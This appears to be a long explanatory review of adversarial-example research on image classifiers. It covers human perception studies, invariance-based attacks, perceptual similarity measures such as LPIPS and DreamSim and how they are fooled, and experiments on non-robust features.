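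The photographs are weaker evidence. Participants who saw the misleading versions rated their confidence at only about 3 out of 5, so many of the pictures may have become hard to recognise without looking like anything else. The budgets were also large, since a 2-norm of 6 is 12 times the leaderboard's budget and an ∞-norm of 0.1 is about three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that lower budgets might make it impossible to fool people, but pointed out that such budgets might also stop attacks from fooling networks.

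### When people change their answer and the network does not

An ordinary adversarial example changes a network's answer but not a person's. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied the reverse, which they call an invariance-based adversarial example. Let f(x) be the network's answer for a picture x, and let O(x) be the label that people give it. The attacker starts with a picture that the network classifies correctly and looks for an altered picture x* such that:

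- f(x*) = f(x), so the network's answer stays the same;
- O(x*) ≠ O(x), and people can still assign x* to one of the categories;
- ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, so the change stays within the budget.

Without the last condition, the task would be trivial, because the attacker could submit any ordinary picture that the network already misclassifies in the right way. In one of the paper's examples, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but overly invariant networks still classify the new image as a 3.

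Tramèr and colleagues automated the search on MNIST. For the 0-"norm", it works as follows:

1. Take a digit, such as an 8.
2. Slightly rotate and shift the training digits from other classes, and pick the version closest to the 8. This might be a 3.
3. Find the pixels where the two differ, and group them into clusters.
4. Apply different combinations of these clusters to the 8, looking for a small change that turns it into a 3.

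The ∞-norm version is simpler and always changes the image by the full 0.3 or 0.4 allowed. Neither version uses a network to make its images, so the same images can be used to test many networks. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the picture gave it the same new label.

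| Change | Success, automated | Success, by hand | Standard network agrees with people | Robust network agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-"norm", about 26 pixels | 55% | – | 80% | 56% |
| ∞-norm, 0.3 | 21% | 26% | 33% | 0% |
| ∞-norm, 0.4 | 37% | 88% | 51% | 16% |

The last two columns cover only pictures whose label had changed for people. The robust network disagreed with people on every such picture at an ∞-norm budget of 0.3, the same budget it had trained with. The other robust networks in the study also did worse than the standard one on all three kinds of change. The samples are small, since only 21 of the 100 automated changes at 0.3 succeeded. The paper's breakdown of the 0-"norm" results adds up to 107 pictures instead of 100, so the 55% may be slightly off.

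Even a network with a mathematical guarantee often disagreed with people about the altered digits. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues built a network and proved that it would label at least 87% of MNIST test digits correctly under any change with an ∞-norm up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered automatically within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it is about the original test-set labels, and people no longer gave those labels to many of the altered digits.

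### Why training in a larger ball makes this worse

Let ε* be the norm of the smallest change to a picture that makes people put it in a different category. If a network gives the same answer for every image within a radius larger than ε* of the original, it must misclassify the changed picture. A radius below ε* avoids this error but doesn't protect against changes that have larger norms and keep the category, such as rotations. If some changes that keep the category have larger norms than some that alter it, no single radius can prevent both kinds of error.

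Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the image by a 2-norm of 19, but random noise with the same 2-norm leaves the goldfinch looking the same. A network whose label stays the same under every change of that size will give the goldfinch and the pineapple the same label.

A better distance than a p-norm could reduce the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that removing it completely is as hard as classification. If a distance always put pictures of the same category closer together than pictures of different categories, a program could classify any new picture perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled example.

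They also trained a series of MNIST networks with ∞-norm budgets from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often on the altered digits. This training protects against ordinary attacks mostly within the budget, but it also tends to make networks ignore meaningful changes larger than the budget. For example, a network trained with a budget of 0.2 did worse than a standard network on category-altering changes of 0.3 or more. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data improved agreement with people, but networks trained with large budgets still did worse than the standard one.

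These networks still score well on unaltered test digits. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to "overly robust" features, which predict the label in a dataset and stay the same under changes large enough to alter an image's real category. For example, the number of pixels brighter than mid-grey is a fairly good clue to whether an MNIST digit is an 8, though presumably a poor one for handwriting in general.

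They proved that such features can exist by constructing a simple task. Each input has a hidden category z, which is either +1 or −1, and consists of these numbers:

- x₁ = z/2. People label the input by the sign of x₁, so their label cannot change under any perturbation with an ∞-norm below 1/2.
- x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise.
- x₃ to x_{d+2} are random numbers with mean z/√d and variance k, so each gives only a weak hint about z.

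In the real world, k is high. At k = 100, x₂ matches z only 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance. But people who assemble datasets tend to remove unusual examples. Tramèr and colleagues represent this by lowering k to 1 + α, where α is small. At α = 0.1, x₂ matches z about 95% of the time.

A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ is then about 95% accurate on the dataset. It is extremely robust by the usual measure, even though it ignores x₁, the only number that matters to people. It keeps its accuracy under any change with an ∞-norm up to 0.99, because x₂ is always 1 or −1 and a change that small cannot reverse its sign. But a change of just over 0.5 can reverse x₁, and with it the label that people give.

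A classifier trained for ordinary accuracy has the opposite problem. It gives nearly all unaltered inputs the same labels people do, but it also uses the many weak hints, so tiny changes to all of them, proportional in size to 1/√d, can add up and make it misclassify the input.

The proof shows that a feature can survive every change in a norm ball without being one that people use, so robustness alone does not make a feature meaningful. It does not show how common overly robust features are in photographs.

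### Invalid pictures in the main benchmark

The MNIST budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are roughly ten times the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether images keep their labels at the smaller budget by examining those that their best network misclassified. Under the leaderboard's attacks, the network correctly classified 73.71% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and misclassified the other 2,629.

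Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can process pictures, labelled each of the 2,629 attacked pictures and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the originals. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence.

Even by this lenient standard, 727 of the pictures, or 28% of the network's apparent errors, were invalid. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most human raters chose the same wrong category as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues describe other invalid pictures as ambiguous, with no clear object of the right class.

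On average, the human raters correctly labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked pictures. Adding the 7,371 that the network got right gives the paper's estimate of human accuracy, 90.46%. This assumes that people would label all of those correctly too, although the raters never saw them. People make mistakes even on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures (their accuracy was 91% and 93% in Sharif and colleagues' studies), so the true figure is probably lower.

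However, the attack did not cause all of the raters' errors. Bartoldson and colleagues report that accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals. If that means 25 percentage points, the raters would have mislabelled around 300 of the pictures even without the attack, which accounts for about 3 of the missing 10 points.

Three raters from the researchers' own team are also a very small and unusual sample. They knew what the study was for, and may have been better or worse than other people at reading attacked thumbnails. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledged the small sample and put some of the pictures in an online quiz so others could check. I trust the finding that invalid pictures exist at 8/255 much more than the exact number.

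Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's score to 79.49% and the estimated score for people to 96.46%. The network still scores about 17 points lower than people on pictures that keep their labels.

Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted curves to show how robust accuracy grows with more data and larger networks. The curves level off near 90%, and they see the match with their estimate of human accuracy as support for a real limit on robust accuracy. The match is suggestive at best, because the human estimate depends on which pictures this network got wrong.

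RobustBench's main leaderboard does not remove invalid pictures and has no column or note about them. It ranks the network from Bartoldson and colleagues first, at the original 73.71%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists that network as the leader. The 75.28% that Bunzel gives for the most robust network is the score of MeanSparse, a modified version of the Bartoldson network, on the four standard attacks. A stronger attack has since lowered that score to 73.10%.

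Wu, Song and colleagues report a higher score, 74.97% on the same four attacks, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They used a different type of network, and their result is not on the leaderboard.

### Would smaller budgets or larger pictures help?

A small enough budget would preserve every label, but ε* varies from picture to picture, so a budget that is safe for the most fragile picture is stricter than the others need. Sharif and colleagues suggested setting a separate threshold for each picture, but noted that without a reliable automatic method, a person might have to judge every one. Smaller budgets also may not remove the side effects of training. In the MNIST experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 were more vulnerable than a standard network to changes that altered a picture's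 category, though those changes were much larger than the training budget.

With the same ∞-norm limit, an attacker has more room to change a larger picture, although CIFAR-10 pictures may be unusually easy to turn into something else because they are only 32 pixels wide. At a limit of 8/255, the largest possible 2-norm of the change rises from 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 picture to about 16 on a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a change of 16/255 was enough to make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet category. They add that an attacker can cover a small object in any picture with a small 2-norm change. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues, who used small 2-norm perturbations to change how people categorised ImageNet pictures, but Bartoldson and colleagues leave open how much invalid pictures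 affect other benchmarks.

Standard networks can be too invariant as well, at least for large changes. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered CIFAR-10 pictures by at least a chosen 2-norm while keeping a standard network's answer correct. Five people then tried to identify the pictures and could answer "cannot tell".

| 2-norm of the change | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
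| People, network's answer preserved | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 8% |
| People, random noise of equal norm | 85% | 81% | 50% | 44% | 5% |
| Standard network, answer preserved | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For the pictures that preserved the network's answer, each figure for people is based on only 12 to 40 judgements, but the gap at the largest norms is too wide to be due to chance. A robust network also kept its answer on every picture at the largest norm, so adversarial training did not solve the problem. Most of these pictures became unrecognisable without turning into another category, so they do not meet Tramèr and colleagues' definition.

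In Borji's study, people did as well on images altered by a 2-norm of 2.5, five times the leaderboard's budget, as on unaltered ones. This doesn't show that every change of that size preserves an image's meaning, because Borji did not design the changes to mislead people. In Sharif and colleagues' study, people's accuracy at a 2-norm of 6 was 89% when the attack targeted only the network and 57% when it also targeted people.

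## Do other distance measures match human judgement better?

P-norms ignore where the pixel changes fall and what the original picture looks like. Researchers have proposed many distances that take these into account, and the better ones match human judgement clearly more often than p-norms do. They match it least reliably on pictures altered to fool a network, which are the pictures that matter most for research on adversarial examples.

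### SSIM

SSIM, which dates from 2004, compares two pictures patch by patch. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average pixel values of a patch in the two pictures, and σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations. Let σ₁₂ be the covariance, which is positive when both patches get lighter and darker in the same places. SSIM multiplies three terms:

- luminance: 2μ₁μ₂ / (μ₁² + μ₂²)
- contrast: 2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)
- structure: σ₁₂ / (σ₁σ₂)

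The full formula adds a small constant to the top and bottom of each fraction to avoid dividing by zero. Each term is 1 when the patches match, and the score for a whole picture is the average of its patch scores.

Unlike a norm, SSIM accounts for masking by texture. If noise with variance v is added to a patch with variance σ², the product of SSIM's contrast and structure terms is 2σ²/(2σ² + v). This equals 0.67 when the two variances are equal and 0.95 when the patch's variance is ten times the noise's.

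SSIM handles movement badly, though. With the 4 by 4 striped picture from earlier as a single patch, SSIM is 0.998 after every value changes by 0.03, close to 0 when mid-grey replaces the stripes, and almost −1 when the stripes slide by one pixel, because every light pixel now lines up with a dark one. The 2-norm gives the same order, and also counts the shift as worse than erasing the stripes. Zhang, Isola and colleagues point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) that SSIM's designers did not intend it for shifted or warped pictures.

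### LPIPS

Zhang and colleagues measured distance in the responses of a neural network instead. Their measure, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), works as follows:

1. Run both pictures through a network that has already learned some other task, such as AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. Each layer produces a grid of positions, with a list of responses at each position.
2. Scale every list to a length of 1.
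3. At each position, subtract one picture's list from the other's and multiply each difference by a weight.
4. Square the results and add them up, then average over the positions and sum over the layers.

The distance is Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σᵢ ‖wₗ ⊙ (yₗᵢ − y′ₗᵢ)‖₂², where layer l has Nₗ positions, y and y′ are the scaled responses to the two pictures, wₗ is the layer's list of weights, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. In the standard version, only the weights are fitted to human choices. The AlexNet version has 1,152 weights, and about half came out as zero.

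Zhang and colleagues collected the BAPPS dataset of 484,000 human judgements to fit and test the weights. In the main task, participants saw a 64 by 64 pixel patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, colour changes, compression, and flawed output from neural networks and image-processing software.

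Five people judged each test example. If four of them preferred one version, a measure that also picked it scored 80% on that example. People don't score 100% either, because they disagree with each other. When preferences split 80 to 20, two people chosen at random agree 68% of the time.

Averaged over six test sets, people scored 73.9%, LPIPS with AlexNet 69.8%, the 2-norm 63.2% and SSIM 63.1%. Guessing would score 50%. LPIPS closed about 60% of the gap between the 2-norm and people. Its advantage over the 2-norm was largest on ordinary distortions such as noise and blur (73.9% against 59.9%) and smaller on the output of real image-processing software (65.3% against 60.3%).

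Most of the improvement comes from what the network learned for its original task. AlexNet scored 68.9% with all the weights equal, while an untrained network with random connections scored 64.3%, hardly better than the 2-norm. Retraining all of AlexNet on human choices raised its score from 76.8% to 80.6% on the kinds of distortion used in the retraining, but lowered it from 65.0% to 64.3% on the output of real image-processing software. Some of what the network learned from those choices therefore applied only to the training distortions.

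### DreamSim and whole pictures

LPIPS compares pictures position by position, which suits noise and blur better than changes of pose or layout. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) introduced a measure for whole pictures that combines three large networks. CLIP and OpenCLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and DINO learned from pictures without labels. Each network turns a picture into one list of numbers, and DreamSim joins the three lists end to end. The distance between two pictures is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their joined lists.

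For tuning and testing, Fu and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of three pictures with Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from text. The pictures in each set came from the same prompt but differed in details such as pose, viewpoint, colour or the number of objects. Participants chose which of two pictures was more like the third. Over ten rounds of voting, the researchers dropped every set on which people disagreed. The final dataset, NIGHTS, has 20,019 sets, each with at least six unanimous votes.

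| Measure | Agreement with people on BAPPS | Agreement with people on NIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| 2-norm | 63.2% | 57.1% |
| SSIM | 63.1% | 57.3% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 69.8% | 70.7% |
| DreamSim | similar to LPIPS | 96.2% |
| Other people | 73.9% | 100%, by design |

*The 2-norm's score on NIGHTS is that of the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which ranks pictures of equal size identically.*

DreamSim's 96.2% applies only to comparisons on which everybody agrees, since the researchers discarded about 80% of the sets. Even on these easy cases, the 2-norm and SSIM did little better than guessing. Most of DreamSim's advantage came from the three networks, which together scored 90.8% before tuning. Tuning them on NIGHTS made them agree with people more on BAPPS but less on THINGS, a dataset of judgements about which kinds of object are alike.

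Similarity also depends on what someone is comparing. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, showed people three generated pictures and asked which was the odd one out in a named respect, such as lighting, pose or background. Two people gave the same answer 67.5% of the time. DreamSim agreed with a person 50.5% of the time and LPIPS 46.2%. Guessing would give 33.3%.

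Neither measure could have done well, because each gives the same answer whatever the question. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that received the question in words, reached only 58.4%. Wang and colleagues then trained a model on answers to about 235,000 such questions, and it came within 2.8 points of the agreement between people. Someone must decide which kinds of similarity matter before a single distance can settle which changes an attacker may make. For example, changing a car's colour matters little if the categories are "car" and "ship", but might matter a great deal to a witness.

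### Closer, or just noticeable?

LPIPS's scores seem to conflict with the experiment by Sen and colleagues, in which one just-noticeable change to the macaw picture had a feature distance more than seven times that of another. This is partly because the two experiments set different tasks. Participants in the BAPPS task compared two distortions, often both easy to see, and a measure only has to rank them as participants did. To pass Sen and colleagues' test, it must give the same value to every just-noticeable change to a picture.

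Feature distances have also done well at predicting what people notice, so the difference in tasks can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues showed a second group of participants an original and a distorted patch for one second each and asked whether they were the same. Across many distance measures, a measure's score on this task had a correlation of 0.93 with its score on the forced-choice task.

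*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) repeated the same-or-different task with adversarial examples. The study used seven kinds of attack at three strengths and collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs of pictures. Across combinations of attack and strength, the average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. Even distances based on an untrained network's responses matched people's answers better than the 2-norm did.

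The target of the attacks probably matters more. Laidlaw and colleagues made their attacks against robust classifiers but measured LPIPS with AlexNet, so most of the attacks were not designed to change AlexNet's responses in particular. Sen and colleagues, by contrast, included an attack on the same network they used to compute their distance. The averages also hide errors on individual pictures. Like the ratings that Fezza and colleagues collected, they cover changes ranging from faint to obvious, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

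### Fooling the measure

An attacker can also target a perceptual metric directly. In one of two such attacks in *E-LPIPS* (Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, 2019), a program altered a photograph to bring it closer to an unrelated one, while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original no larger than that of a slightly noisy copy. When LPIPS used VGG, another ImageNet classifier, the altered images were on average 16 times as far from the original in 2-norm as the noisy copy was, and the published examples look very different from the original.

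The other attack kept the 2-norm distance small and raised the LPIPS distance as much as possible. The LPIPS distance between the altered photographs and their originals was about three times the distance between different photographs in the collection.

Neither result is supported by human ratings. This hardly matters for the first attack, since anyone can see that the pictures differ. It matters more for the second, because Kettunen and colleagues assumed that two images look the same if the 2-norm distance between them is small, which is the assumption LPIPS was supposed to replace.

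*R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) relied on a similar assumption. Its authors changed the pictures in a test set by at most 0.05 in ∞-norm, which raised LPIPS above 0.5 for nearly every picture, and they called these changes nearly imperceptible. But 0.05 is almost 13/255, and the participants in Redgrave and Czajka's study spotted more than 80% of attacks at 8/255. Some of the increase in LPIPS may therefore have been justified.

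Kettunen and colleagues also ran a test that didn't depend on this assumption. They used the same kind of matrix as Berardino and colleagues to calculate how strongly LPIPS responds to tiny changes in different directions. The largest eigenvalue was on average about 112 million times the smallest, so a change in the least sensitive direction must have a 2-norm roughly 10,000 times larger than one in the most sensitive direction to produce the same LPIPS distance. An attacker can use this to make large changes that produce a small LPIPS distance, or small changes that produce a large one.

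### Making the measures harder to fool

E-LPIPS, the fix that Kettunen and colleagues proposed, applies the same random shifts, flips, dimming, shrinking and colour-channel swaps to both pictures before measuring the distance between them. It averages the distance over many random draws of these changes, at least 300 for a precise result. It also uses more of the network's layers and switches off 1% of the responses at random.

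The first attack then moved pictures only 3 times as far as the noisy copy, compared with 16 times before. The second attack raised the distance to 0.63 times the average distance between different photographs, compared with about 3 times before. Agreement with people on BAPPS was 69.2%, between the scores of two ordinary versions of LPIPS.

Similar averaging has failed to protect classifiers, but Kettunen and colleagues argue that a distance measure is harder to attack than a classifier because the attacker must control responses throughout the network, not just change the final answer. Ghazanfari and colleagues doubted that averaging would withstand attacks and used adversarial training instead. During training, an attacker altered one of the two distorted patches to make the measure give the wrong answer, and the measure learned to give the human answer despite the change.

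The resulting measure, R-LPIPS, only partly fixes the problem. On ordinary distortions, an attack of 8/255 on one patch reduced LPIPS's agreement with people from 74.6% to 64.2%, and R-LPIPS's from 70.9% to 66.3%. On distortions made by neural networks, LPIPS fell from 83.5% to 70.0% and R-LPIPS from 83.0% to 75.2%. R-LPIPS did slightly worse than LPIPS under this attack on one of the six kinds of picture, black-and-white photographs coloured by software.

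In 2025 Francesco Croce and colleagues applied the same idea to CLIP. They reported that distances from adversarially trained CLIP networks were harder to attack and, before any tuning on human choices, agreed with people better than existing measures did. *LipSim* (2023) aims for provable robustness rather than resistance to known attacks. But like the guarantees for classifiers, such a proof covers perturbations up to a given norm, so it still uses a norm to limit the attacker.

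### Replacing the norm in adversarial training

Laidlaw and colleagues use LPIPS in adversarial training. Their method, perceptual adversarial training, keeps the usual two nested optimisations but replaces the norm ball with the set of all images within an LPIPS distance ε of the original. Because there is no quick way to bring an image back inside that set, their main attack maximises the loss minus a penalty, λ × max(0, d − ε), which is zero while the LPIPS distance d is at most ε and grows with d beyond that.

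The researchers tested the networks on 100 of ImageNet's classes with five attacks that perceptual training had not used. Two were norm attacks, one altered the numbers that a JPEG file stores, one bent the picture slightly and one shifted its colours. They used their same-or-different experiment to make all five attacks about equally visible.

| Training | Unaltered | ∞-norm | 2-norm | JPEG | Bending | Recolouring | All five |
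|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| ∞-norm | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| 2-norm | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| LPIPS | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

*The last column is the share of pictures that the network classified correctly under every one of the five attacks.*

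The network trained with LPIPS did much better than the others against all five attacks together. Nearly all of its advantage over the 2-norm network came from bending and recolouring, and it was slightly worse on the other three attacks and on unaltered pictures.

Laidlaw and colleagues also report each network's average accuracy on attacks it had not trained against: 46.4% for the LPIPS network and 31.5% for the 2-norm network. The two averages cover different attacks. The 2-norm network's average appears to include its near-zero score on the strongest LPIPS attack, while the LPIPS network's average excludes that attack because the network had trained on a version of it. On the four attacks in the table that the 2-norm network had not trained on, the LPIPS network averages 48.6% and the 2-norm network 39.2%, so the gap is about 9 points instead of 15.

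LPIPS probably helps because it assigns similar distances to similarly visible attacks. The p-norms of these attacks differ so much that a norm ball large enough to contain them all would also contain many badly damaged pictures. On CIFAR-10, the better LPIPS network classified 27.8% of pictures correctly under all four attacks tested. A network trained directly on the worst of those four attacks each time reached 21.4%, although it was more accurate on unaltered pictures (84.0% against 71.6%).

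Networks trained with LPIPS still have little protection against a strong attack that limits image changes by their LPIPS distance. The attack reduced accuracy to 2.4% on the ImageNet classes and 9.8% on CIFAR-10. When Ghazanfari and colleagues replaced LPIPS with R-LPIPS in the attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.2%. Both attacks used a limit of 0.5, but R-LPIPS tends to give smaller distances, so the same limit probably allowed larger changes.

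### What people notice when there is no norm limit

Some attacks set no limit on pixel changes and instead try to keep the picture looking natural, for instance by changing only the colours. Researchers often describe the changes as imperceptible. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six of these attacks on 346 online participants who had passed checks of colour vision, understanding and attention.

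Each participant rated 50 ordinary photographs and 50 altered by a single attack, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). They saw the images one at a time, without the originals for comparison. An attack counted as imperceptible if its average rating was within 0.2 points of the average for ordinary photographs.

| Attack | How it alters the picture | Success against the network | Ordinary photographs | Altered photographs |
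|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 |
| cAdv | Recolours some regions | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 |
| NCF | Recolours regions with colours typical of such objects | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 |
| DiffAttack | Uses an image generator | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 |
| AdvPP | Uses an image generator | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 |
| ACA | Uses an image generator | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 |

None of the attacks came close to passing. AdvPP had the smallest gap, at 1.1 points, but it rarely fooled the network. NCF nearly always fooled it but was the easiest attack to spot. Because the network was robust, the attacks may have needed larger changes than they would against a standard network. The participants also knew that some pictures were altered, unlike someone looking at an ordinary photograph.

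Fazlija and colleagues then compared the ratings of individual altered pictures with 15 distance measures, including SSIM, LPIPS and Most Apparent Distortion, which did best in Fezza and colleagues' study. A newer measure, TOPIQ, had the highest rank correlation for any attack, 0.46 on SemAdv's pictures. For AdvPP, no measure got above 0.10.

Noisy ratings partly explain the weak correlations, since NCF's pictures had fewer than two ratings each on average. But AdvPP's pictures had about ten each, and the correlations were no better. The question participants answered probably explains more, because all 15 measures compare a picture with its original, which participants never saw. For example, a car repainted from red to blue is far from the original photograph by these measures but may still look real.

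## What is a non-robust feature, and what did the experiments behind the idea show?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial examples arise from faint patterns in photographs that do predict the correct label. They called these patterns non-robust features. On their account, networks learn the patterns because they improve accuracy, and an attacker changes a network's answer by altering them. Before 2019, most researchers had treated adversarial examples as faults in networks, caused for instance by fitting the training pictures too closely. The definition of a non-robust feature depends on a set of allowed perturbations, in practice a norm ball, so it has every problem that norms have as a measure of what people see.

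### The definitions

Take a task with two classes, and let the label y be +1 for one and −1 for the other. A feature is any function f that turns a picture x into a number. It might measure how furry an animal looks, or add up pixel values in a way that nobody could describe in words. Ilyas and colleagues rescale each feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data, and then define two quantities:

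- Usefulness is E[y × f(x)], the average of the label times the feature. It is 0 if the feature has no correlation with the label, and can be at most 1.
- Robust usefulness is E[min y × f(x + δ)], where the minimum is over all allowed perturbations δ. An attacker, in other words, picks the worst perturbation for each picture before anyone takes the average.

A useful feature is robust if its robust usefulness is positive and non-robust if it is negative. Standard training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't favor robust features over equally useful non-robust ones.

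The researcher chooses which perturbations to allow, and the same feature can be robust under one choice and non-robust under another. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived a formula that makes this easy to check for a linear feature, which is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If a is the list of weights, s is the standard deviation of that sum over the data, and ε is the norm budget, then:

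robust usefulness = usefulness − ε × ‖a‖\* / s

Here ‖a‖\* is the 1-norm of the weights if the budget is in the ∞-norm, and their 2-norm if the budget is in the 2-norm.

Suppose one feature reads a single value of a CIFAR-10 picture and another takes the average of all 3,072. Let both have a usefulness of 0.2, and let their standard deviations be 0.25 and 0.12. With the leaderboard's two budgets, and ignoring the limits of the pixel range, the formula gives:

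| Feature | Usefulness | Under an ∞-norm budget of 8/255 | Under a 2-norm budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel value | 0.2 | 0.07 (robust) | −1.8 (non-robust) |
| Average brightness | 0.2 | −0.06 (non-robust) | 0.12 (robust) |

### Pictures rebuilt from a robust network

If non-robust features in the training pictures cause the vulnerability, removing them should make ordinary training produce a more robust network. Nobody can list all the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network as a filter:

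1. Train a robust network on CIFAR-10. Let g(x) be its responses to picture x in the last layer before the final scores.
2. For each training picture x, pick another training picture at random.
3. Change the second picture's pixels, step by step, until its responses are close to g(x).
4. Give the result the label of x.

The random starting picture has no systematic connection to the label, so whatever links the finished picture to its label should come from features that the robust network uses. For comparison, the researchers built a second dataset in the same way from a standard network's responses.

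| Training pictures | Training method | Unaltered test pictures | Attacked, 2-norm 0.25 | Attacked, 2-norm 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from robust network | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from standard network | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the pictures rebuilt from the robust network gave some robustness, even without attacks, but much less than adversarial training did. Ilyas and colleagues attributed part of this gap to the difference between rebuilt and ordinary photographs. In a version of the experiment that started from random noise, the network's robust accuracy at 0.25 was 62.49% on rebuilt test pictures and 48.27% on ordinary ones.

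Later researchers found the robustness more fragile than these figures suggest. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, trained four kinds of network on rebuilt CIFAR-10 pictures and attacked the networks with an ∞-norm budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy ranged from 7% to 53% against projected gradient descent, but never exceeded 0.4% against the leaderboard's four standard attacks. The networks were so confident about the pictures they classified correctly that the loss hardly changed with the pixels, which left projected gradient descent with almost no gradient to follow.

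That does not refute the original result. A budget of 8/255 allows changes more than three times as large in 2-norm as the 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) also point out that Tsilivis and colleagues trained without the usual random variations of the training images. Li and colleagues' own network kept 18.93% robust accuracy at a 2-norm of 0.5 under the four standard attacks, close to the original 21.85%.

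Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found a similar pattern with ∞-norm attacks. Their network trained on rebuilt pictures scored 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network scored 61.6%. At 8/255, most attacks on the network trained on rebuilt pictures also changed the outputs of other networks trained the same way from different random starting points. Crawford and colleagues take this as a sign that the rebuilt pictures still contain non-robust features that all these networks can learn. The filter therefore seems to remove some non-robust features and leave others.

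### Pictures that look mislabelled

The second construction does the reverse, and tries to leave non-robust features as the only useful guide to the correct label:

1. Train a standard network.
2. For each training picture, choose a target class.
3. Perturb the picture within a small budget until the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Store the perturbed picture with the target class as its label.
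5. Train a new network on these pictures, and test it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

A photograph of a dog might end up with the label "cat" while still looking like a dog. Ilyas and colleagues limited the change to each image to a 2-norm of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, which sorts ImageNet's animal photographs into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects. They chose the target labels in two ways. In random relabelling, every class was equally likely to be the target. In systematic relabelling, each class received the label of the next class on the list.

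| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Systematic relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

*Accuracy on ordinary test pictures with correct labels.*

Random guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would score 10%. In Restricted ImageNet, dogs account for 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes the dataset draws on, so a network that always predicted "dog" would score about 58% if the test pictures keep those proportions. But a network could not learn to do that from either set of relabelled pictures, because random relabelling makes all nine labels about equally common and systematic relabelling gives the dog photographs some other label.

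Systematic relabelling is the stronger test, although its accuracies are lower. With random labels, the visible content of a picture doesn't predict its label, so a network can mostly ignore it. With systematic labels, the visible content predicts the training label almost perfectly but leads to wrong answers on the test set. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call the dogs in the test set cats. The new network scored 43.7%, so it must have relied heavily on the perturbations even though a much more obvious pattern was available.

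Ilyas and colleagues checked this by also testing the networks against the shifted labels and by repeating the construction with perturbations made for a robust network.

| Perturbations made for | Random relabelling, correct test labels | Systematic relabelling, correct test labels | Systematic relabelling, shifted test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Robust network | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

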